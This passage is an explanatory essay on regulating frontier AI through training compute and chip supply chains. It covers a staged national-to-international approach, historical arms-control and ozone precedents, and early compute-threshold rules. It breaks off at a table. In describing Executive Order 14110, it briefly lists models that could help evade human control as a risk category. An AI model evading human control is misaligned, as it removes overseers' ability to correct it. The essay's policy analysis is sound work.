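# Regulating frontier AI training and AI chips nationally first, as a route to international agreement

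## Training runs, AI chips and the idea of regulating in stages

Under staged proposals for governing frontier AI, countries would first regulate the largest AI training runs, and the chips those runs need, within their own borders. Later they would link their national rules by checking one another's compliance, sharing controls on chips and eventually setting up international institutions. The proposals rely on the fact that building the most capable AI systems takes an enormous amount of specialised hardware, which very few companies can make or afford.

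### What a frontier training run takes

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, computers process a huge amount of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the network's output. Training uses more calculation than any other part of development, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The amount grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. People in the field call this calculation, and the hardware that supplies it, "compute". A frontier training run is a run at or near the largest scale yet reached.

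Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 x 10^21 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 x 10^25, ten thousand times as much. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 x 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, and training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and there may be larger runs.

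A worked example shows what such numbers mean in hardware. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, a level at which several early rules and proposals placed their legal threshold. Assume that one H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the common yardstick for AI hardware, delivers 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP/s. (This is a round working figure, below the chip's rated peak, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.) One chip would then need 2.5 x 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years. A developer that wants to finish in 100 days has 8.64 x 10^6 seconds, so the number of chips is:

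10^26 ÷ (4 x 10^14 x 8.64 x 10^6) ≈ 29,000

At the same rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145,000 chips for 100 days. Doubling the length of the run would halve the number of chips needed. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers usually put them close together, with very fast links between them, in a data centre that can supply the power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site Amazon and Anthropic use has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, the 29,000 chips in the example would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes.

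This is a modest run by the standards of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power available to them in December 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The uncertainty is wide (1 to 2.5 million for DeepMind), but on the median figure the example run would occupy less than 2% of OpenAI's chips for a little over three months. A legal threshold fixed in FLOP therefore covers smaller and smaller runs relative to the industry's capacity.

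### Who makes the chips and who holds them

A few firms dominate each step between an AI chip's design and its use. Design involves the most firms, but even there, Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

Most of these designers send their plans to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 nanometres, the label for one of the most advanced generations of chipmaking. TSMC also carries out the packaging step called CoWoS, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on one base. To track AI chips in particular, it may be better to monitor packaging than wafer production. Epoch AI found that the four largest American designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only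 about 12% of advanced logic, so a regulator who tracked every advanced wafer would spend most of the effort on products other than these firms' AI chips.

TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of EUV systems, according to TechInsights in *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor would need a long time to catch up. Sastry and colleagues report the view that a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

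An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research puts SK Hynix's market share at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. Memory makers also buy from ASML. *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply* (Garg, 2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to spend around $8 billion on EUV equipment by the end of 2027.

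The finished chips go mostly to the owners of very large data centres, the "hyperscalers". Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, on Epoch AI's figures. Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. All these figures are based on H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates them by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Real performance may differ from this rated capacity.

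OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, which have their own records of how many chips each developer rents and for how long. Several proposals would give these cloud companies part of the duty to report.

Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each dual-use good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. His count still holds for EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory. It fits chip design less well, because one of the five main designers, Huawei, is Chinese and outside the group of American allies whose cooperation he relies on.

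### Why compute gives governments something to regulate

A government could try to regulate AI through data, algorithms, engineers or finished models. Arguments for regulating compute instead usually cite four of its properties, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board sets out in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists.

Training frontier AI requires huge computing resources, and the Board says the amount needed has doubled about every six months for a decade.

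Compute is detectable because large-scale development needs large clusters of hardware in data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Sastry and colleagues add that outsiders can often work out from public information which companies have a great deal of compute, even when no law requires them to report it.

Compute is also excludable, because suppliers can refuse to deliver chips and cloud companies can refuse to rent them out, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. The Board observes that this also makes compute contested, since some countries already restrict its export.

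Finally, computing power is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and interconnections, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Talent has no comparable measure, and Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control where scientists work and what they think about.

The Board's fifth argument is concentration, since a verification system would need the consent of only a few players. Sastry and colleagues think the narrow supply chain strengthens the other properties. A handful of chip factories would be much easier to monitor than a thousand.

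Excludability and quantifiability come from the hardware itself and would survive most changes in AI research. Necessity is less secure because it depends on how companies currently build AI. Detectability is also limited. A satellite can find a data centre, but the same chips can train a model or run it for customers, and in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute; much of the rest goes to cloud customers and to the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. Finding a data centre is therefore evidence of capacity, but inspectors need further methods to learn what its chips have computed, and researchers are still developing them.

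Most product regulation applies to finished products, but Sastry and colleagues argue for intervening during training because a finished model is very hard to contain. One copy runs on relatively little hardware, a thief can steal the weights, and a developer can publish them. A model may also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customer uses it. They still expect any regime to include rules on deployment, but think such rules are inadequate by themselves against the most severe risks.

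### The staged argument

Belfield describes at length how national rules could lead to international ones. The argument has four main claims, each of which depends on the one before.

1. National rules create reporting, regulators and measuring tools. A government that wants notice of large training runs has to decide how to count FLOP, set up an office that can read the notices, and learn enough about data centres to notice a run that nobody reported. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, likewise expect that technical checks on chips might first arise nationally, as a way for a government to know whether companies in its own jurisdiction obey its laws.
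2. These tools let a state show others what its firms do. Agreements on arms control have often depended on a state's ability to demonstrate compliance, and Sastry and colleagues argue that agreements become more feasible the better states can convey this information.
3. Other states can then match the rules and check that everyone keeps them. Belfield sees motives on both sides of the table here. Governments do not want rivals to undercut their standards, and multinational developers do not want to file slightly different paperwork in a dozen countries.
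4. Access to chips rewards joining. States that accept the common rules may buy the newest chips, and states that refuse may not. Belfield thinks the reward would last because chips are hard to stockpile: each generation is soon out of date, so a developer at the frontier has to keep buying.

Regulating in stages depends on each stage leading to the next. Belfield expects institutions, once they exist, to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. If he is wrong, a country could build an excellent national regime that has no effect abroad.

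The staged approach could also fail if the tools that national rules create measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, although its total development, including experiments, probably used more. A rule based only on the final run would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Better algorithms could let developers reach a given capability with fewer FLOP, and some narrow models may be dangerous at low compute. Belfield himself says that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if more compute stopped improving performance, or if developers learned to spread a run over many distant sites.

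A state may also know what its firms are doing but still be unable to convince a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board writes that, between adversaries, chips would have to detect tampering and several countries would have to audit them for hidden back doors. Expert estimates of what a hardware-based system would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Bernabei and colleagues also ask who the verifiers would be and how they would protect what they learn, since companies have trade secrets.

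Other governments may decline to match the rules. Bernabei and colleagues cite France's AI Commission, which complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. They also expect similar reluctance from countries that are only now building an AI industry. Developers could also rent data-centre capacity in a country with looser rules.

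The offer of chips could also push states away. Belfield accepts that a country without access has a reason to smuggle chips, make do with less compute and build its own supply chain. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least in rated FLOP/s, after Nvidia's official exports paused. The whole sequence may also take too long. Belfield allows "years or decades" for the institutions he describes, but at fivefold growth a year, the largest training run becomes more than a hundred times larger in three years.

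Under the staged approach, a state regulates its own developers without waiting for other states, and treats the resulting reports, regulators and measuring tools as groundwork for a later agreement. Under the treaty-first approach, the main powers adopt limits together, before or instead of separate national ones. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts from such an agreement and covers how its members could check on one another. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks powerful AI would most likely kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions.

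## How earlier technologies moved from national to international control, 1946 to 1997

Governments tried a treaty-first approach to nuclear weapons in 1946, and it failed within the year. Over the next five decades they built a patchwork of national laws, an inspection agency, a treaty and controls on suppliers. Belfield uses this patchwork as a model for his proposed "IAEA for AI", though critics dispute the analogy. Ozone-depleting chemicals, biological weapons and chemical weapons came under international control by other routes. A case supports the argument for regulating nationally first only if a national step came before the international agreement and helped bring it about. The order is easy to establish from the dates, but it is much harder to show that the national step contributed to the agreement.

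### Nuclear energy

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its very first resolution to set up an Atomic Energy Commission, which was to propose ways of controlling the new technology. At that point only the United States had the bomb. Its proposal began with a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whose plan appeared in March as the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The consultants did not believe that inspectors could make national nuclear programmes safe. They wanted an international authority to own or run every activity that could yield material for a bomb. The United States would destroy its weapons once that authority was working, as Fischer recounts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. (David Fischer took part in negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency,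 the IAEA, and later worked there.)

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. He presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. On 31 December ten members voted for Baruch's proposal, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the proposal as a dead letter by early 1947.

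The order of the steps was part of the problem. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything of comparable value. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. The United States could still have withdrawn after the survey. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto.

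They also think the plan would have failed anyway. Stalin had ordered his own bomb programme days after Hiroshima, many American officials wanted to keep the monopoly, and Soviet leaders would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to their state. If they are right, the failure in 1946 is weak evidence against treaty-first approaches in general, because a staged plan would have faced the same opposition from both governments.

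Congress was writing a national law at the same time. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally offered the prospect of some exchange of scientific information with other countries. A severe secrecy clause was added in committee in April, according to the timeline in *Liminal 1946* (2013), from the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. Truman signed the bill in August. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb, and prohibited anyone from transferring or exporting significant amounts of uranium without a licence.

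As written, the Act suited a staged move from national to international control. Any later treaty would override the provisions of the Act that conflicted with it. The Act also barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Safeguards are agreed standards and inspections that show a technology is used only as permitted.

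The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 probably made international agreement harder. Fischer cites the judgement that it left an early transfer of weapons to international control "virtually impossible" without further legislation. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the fight over the bill divided Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should run the nuclear programme, and the same camps then opposed each other over international control. Scientists who had campaigned for an international authority spent much of 1946 lobbying on the domestic bill. Truman picked Baruch as negotiator largely because Congress would accept him, although he knew little about the subject. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the split might have been milder if Congress had taken up the domestic law after the international talks, whereas the staged approach recommends passing domestic law first.

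The United States, Britain and Canada meanwhile tried to corner the supply of uranium. In October 1946 an American delegate proposed that countries left without uranium should have to "pay the price of admission" by giving up nuclear weapons. For several years the three governments bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime project, had expected it to need up to 20 years. In 1963 South Africa sold uranium to France without safeguards, at a third of the price Canada had quoted for uranium with safeguards.

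By 1953, American companies feared losing reactor sales to British and Canadian rivals, and the US policy of denying nuclear technology to other countries was visibly failing. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would spread peaceful nuclear technology and reduce military stockpiles. Congress opened the civilian nuclear industry to private firms in 1954. In 1956, 81 countries approved the statute of the new agency, the IAEA, which began work in 1957. It had little to do at first, and Fischer writes in *Looking back* that by then none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to start soon.

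The first IAEA safeguards, in 1961, covered only research reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. According to Fischer in the IAEA Bulletin (1997), a government could refuse any individual inspector, received at least a week's notice of each routine visit, and chose the route by which the inspector entered and left. The Soviet Union opposed even these limited safeguards until 1963. By 1968 the IAEA had rules for reactors of every size, fuel fabrication plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, but the rules still mostly applied to single plants or shipments. By then France and China had also tested nuclear bombs, in 1960 and 1964.

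The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 extended safeguards to whole countries. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to build any and accepted IAEA checks on all its nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful technology. Each of these members must run a national system that records how much material it holds and where. IAEA inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and look for unexplained differences.

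This division of labour is the closest nuclear parallel to the staged approach, since international inspectors build on national records. Governments argued about it for years. Japan wanted the IAEA to check only that a state was operating its accounting system, not whether the results were right. Euratom, the European nuclear body, wanted to do the inspecting itself, with the IAEA making spot checks. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted on independent measurements and got them, but the agreement with Euratom came into force only in 1977. Japan got similar terms on condition that it built a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's, so in this case the international agreement shaped the national system, not the reverse.

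Supplier controls came next. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful, while West Germany and France were agreeing to sell sensitive plants to countries that might want a bomb. The main exporters met in London and agreed common rules that extended safeguards to certain designs as well as equipment, so a country that copied an imported plant had to open the copy to inspection too. Under American pressure France cancelled a sale to Pakistan, but Pakistan already had the blueprints. In 1978 Congress ordered the government to renegotiate almost all its nuclear cooperation agreements on stricter terms. Yugoslavia, which was buying an American reactor, protested angrily to the IAEA, without success. In this case national law could change conditions abroad because the buyer depended on the seller.

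Until the 1990s, the largest gap in the inspections was that routine inspectors went only to agreed points in plants that the state had declared. Fischer complains of an obsession with small discrepancies in the accounts of known plants while Iraq was building secret ones. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, and a confrontation with North Korea, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. It gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared work, but each state has to accept it separately. Fischer expected the IAEA to go on relying on national intelligence as well, such as the Soviet satellite that detected South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test in 1977.

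Nuclear control did move from national law to international inspection, but this took more than half a century. Meanwhile, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### The ozone layer

The ozone case best fits the argument that national regulation can lead to international agreement, though less closely than the dates alone suggest. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants or simple pumps, which were often cheaper.

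In 1980 the European Community instead capped its capacity to produce CFCs, at a level well above what its factories were producing, and cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%. When international talks began, the countries that had banned CFC aerosols wanted everyone to do the same, while the Community wanted everyone to cap capacity. Each side proposed the rule that would cost its own industry least. National regulation had come first, as the staged approach recommends, but for several years the differences between national rules gave negotiators another point of disagreement. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

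Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American producers also faced possible further regulation at home, because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency broad powers over threats to the ozone layer in 1977 and an environmental group had sued to make the agency use them. If limits were coming, the producers preferred limits that bound their foreign competitors too. In 1986 DuPont, the largest of them, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. I think the prospect of stricter national rules mattered more than the aerosol ban itself, because it gave a powerful industry a reason to want an international agreement.

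The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halved it by the end of the century. Under Article 4, members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, and from 1993 they faced restrictions on exporting to them. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-members. A country outside the Protocol would lose both its supply and its export markets, and the penalty grew with every new member. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was meeting the limits.

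The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still did not join. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to pay for the transition. China and India joined within two years.

The Protocol has no inspectors. Governments report what they produce, import and export, and scientists can compare the totals with measurements of the air. In 2018 such measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. No comparable measurement would reveal a secret stock of germs.

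### Biological weapons

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 and tabled a draft in July 1969. That November President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and it destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. The United States sacrificed little, because its commanders had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that biological weapons would mainly help poorer states that could not afford a nuclear arsenal.

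In 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on dealing with biological and chemical weapons together, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article IV requires each state to enforce the ban at home. The Convention requires no declarations and provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

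This sequence was the quickest of the four, taking less than three years from unilateral step to treaty, but it had the worst result. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the Convention's official texts, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. From the early 1970s it used a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover for work that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

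Nixon's example evidently didn't persuade the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the American renunciation and assumed the work had continued in secret. The United States had stopped, but it had no accepted way to prove it. The second step of the staged argument is supposed to fill that gap, which a national decision to stop does not fill unless outsiders can check it.

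Members negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose honest companies' secrets.

### Chemical weapons

Nixon also halted American production of chemical weapons in 1969, but no treaty had followed by the time production resumed in 1987. Progress toward a treaty came from several other measures. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, a group of exporting countries began in 1985 to coordinate their controls on the ingredients. In the late 1980s governments ran trial inspections at chemical plants on their own territory and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came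 into force in April 1997.

The trial inspections support the argument for regulating nationally first, because governments learned at home what inspectors could see without exposing trade secrets. The rules for private industry, however, started in the treaty and then passed into national law. Article VII requires each member to make the banned activities a crime for anyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad, and to set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate in The Hague. A government cannot declare what its companies make unless it has the power to ask them, so in practice members need laws that compel companies to report and to admit inspectors.

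How much a company must disclose depends on the chemical and the quantity. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules:

| Type of chemical | When a plant must be declared | When it becomes open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close relatives, with few peaceful uses | Almost any production, under strict limits | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with some commercial use | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration threshold |
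| Schedule 3: ingredients made in bulk for industry | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

Members must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, because a company could convert some of them to make weapons. A member that suspects a hidden site can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, and the inspectorate's governing council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No member asked for one in the Convention's first 25 years.

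Trade also gave countries a reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and the ban has covered Schedule 2 chemicals since 2000. The main American chemical industry association supported ratification because its companies stood to lose export business if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty days before it came into force, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. An international agreement can thus lead to national regulation, but national legislators can weaken the agreed terms when they write them into law.

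### Conditions for agreement, and the limits of four cases

Readily available substitutes made restraint easier in most of these episodes. Spray-can makers could use other propellants, and the United States had nuclear weapons in place of biological weapons. Fischer notes that some countries able to build a bomb have relied on an ally's nuclear protection instead. A developer that gives up a frontier training run has no obvious substitute, at least while more compute keeps producing better models.

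Concentrated supply helped reactor exporters and CFC makers set terms for everyone else. International control was also possible without it, since the Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of plants in dozens of countries. Efforts to control uranium through concentrated supply failed because the Soviet Union found its own deposits and South Africa broke with the other suppliers. The NPT, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention all gave members access to goods or markets that non-members could lose, while the Biological Weapons Convention offered much less of this.

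Inspection matters most where a state can gain a military advantage by cheating in secret. Inspection methods may partly explain the contrast between the two weapons conventions, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the Cold War had also ended by the time governments accepted chemical inspections. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that new ways of verifying missiles in the 1980s widened the range of politically possible deals and eventually allowed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. This supports investing in verification before an agreement is in sight, but it doesn't show that domestic regulation is the best way to develop it.

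Four cases are too few to establish a rule. All four ended in a treaty, so they leave out national steps that failed to produce one. In 1977, for example, President Carter put off commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel in the United States, hoping that other countries would follow, but Britain, France and Japan continued. The cases are also not independent, because the United States made an important early move in all four and the negotiators of later treaties had studied the earlier ones. Other events, such as the discovery of the ozone hole and the end of the Cold War, came between the national steps and the agreements and may have been the main cause of the agreements.

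Zaidi and Dafoe caution that their study covers a single case, the attempt to control the atom after 1945, and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore advise looking at how people made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. On that evidence, national action helped international agreement when it gave an industry a reason to want common rules, as in the ozone talks, or gave governments practice at inspection, as in the chemical weapons talks. It did harm in 1946, when a domestic political fight used up time and goodwill that the international plan needed.

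## The first rules based on training compute, 2022 to 2024

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but it did not yet require American developers to report their training runs. Over the next two years, officials in Washington and Brussels and legislators in California wrote rules for developers. All three sets used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

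### The case for regulating before release

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early, detailed case for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought rules on particular uses of AI, such as policing or power grids, would miss some of the worst risks. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users find ways around the safeguards on a released one. Models also spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

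The proposal had three parts. Experts, companies and civil society would write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would need a way to make companies comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification to fines to licensing, which requires government approval before an activity can go ahead.

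A licence to deploy would work much like the approval of a new drug. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to develop, because a model can be stolen or used internally before release. Licences to develop are rarer, but the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registers most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens. An AI developer might have to show adequate security against theft and assess the risks before starting a training run.

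The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and accepted that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. It warned that hasty rules could become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and that a regulator without its own experts could end up depending on the companies it supervised. A footnote estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be larger than any yet carried out. The same figure appeared in American policy that October.

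### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first compute threshold in practice. The order corresponds to the first two building blocks because it directed federal agencies to write guidelines and required companies to report. It did not require anyone to get permission to train a model.

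The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), applied to "dual-use foundation models": broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples included models that would help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. A model with safeguards against such uses still counted. Its developer had to report:

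- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

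Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. An H100 has a rated peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format, so the threshold equalled about 100,000 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier (4 x 10^14 FLOP/s per chip), a cluster that size would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

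The Commerce Department was also to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and check their customers' names, means of payment, internet addresses and other identifying details.

A customer could have stayed outside the provisional definition for these cloud reports by accepting a slower run. The definition covered only runs that exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who rented 29,000 H100s for 100 days would have passed the first threshold, but the cluster's peak speed at 16-bit precision would have been less than a third of the second.

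Biden based the order's cloud rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. He based its domestic reporting rules on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that Biden was overreaching by stretching the Defense Production Act into a power to regulate AI, when earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises.

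The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would notify the department of large runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The proposal settled some points the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and "training" would include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

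President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) noted soon afterwards that many of the rules the order had called for stayed in place until agencies withdrew them. Still, the revocation shows how fragile the first step of the staged approach can be. Other governments had little reason to base a long-term agreement on American reporting requirements that the next president could abolish with a signature.

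### The European threshold and California's bill

The European Union wrote its threshold into legislation, which is harder to undo. The AI Act, adopted on 13 June 2024, has a category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*).

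Providers in this category have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, although these duties did not apply until 2025. Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs a practical way to decide which models to focus on.

The American threshold was ten times higher and was aimed at future models. The Commerce Department wrote in 2024 that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", while GPT-4 was already above the European threshold. Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 with the same threshold as the American rule, 10^26 operations. The version that passed both houses also required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model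 with at least 3 x 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

SB 1047 went well beyond reporting. Developers would have had to publish safety plans, test for "critical harms" and take reasonable care to prevent them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) summarises the term as covering mass casualties and damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to such harm. Companies would also have had to be able to turn off models under their control (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). The bill would have created a state board to oversee frontier models and imposed duties on firms that supplied the computing power.

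Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where a model was used, or whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. He still thought it unwise to wait for a catastrophe before regulating, and was open to California acting alone if Congress did nothing.

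| Rule | Main compute trigger | Main duties | Position by early 2025 |
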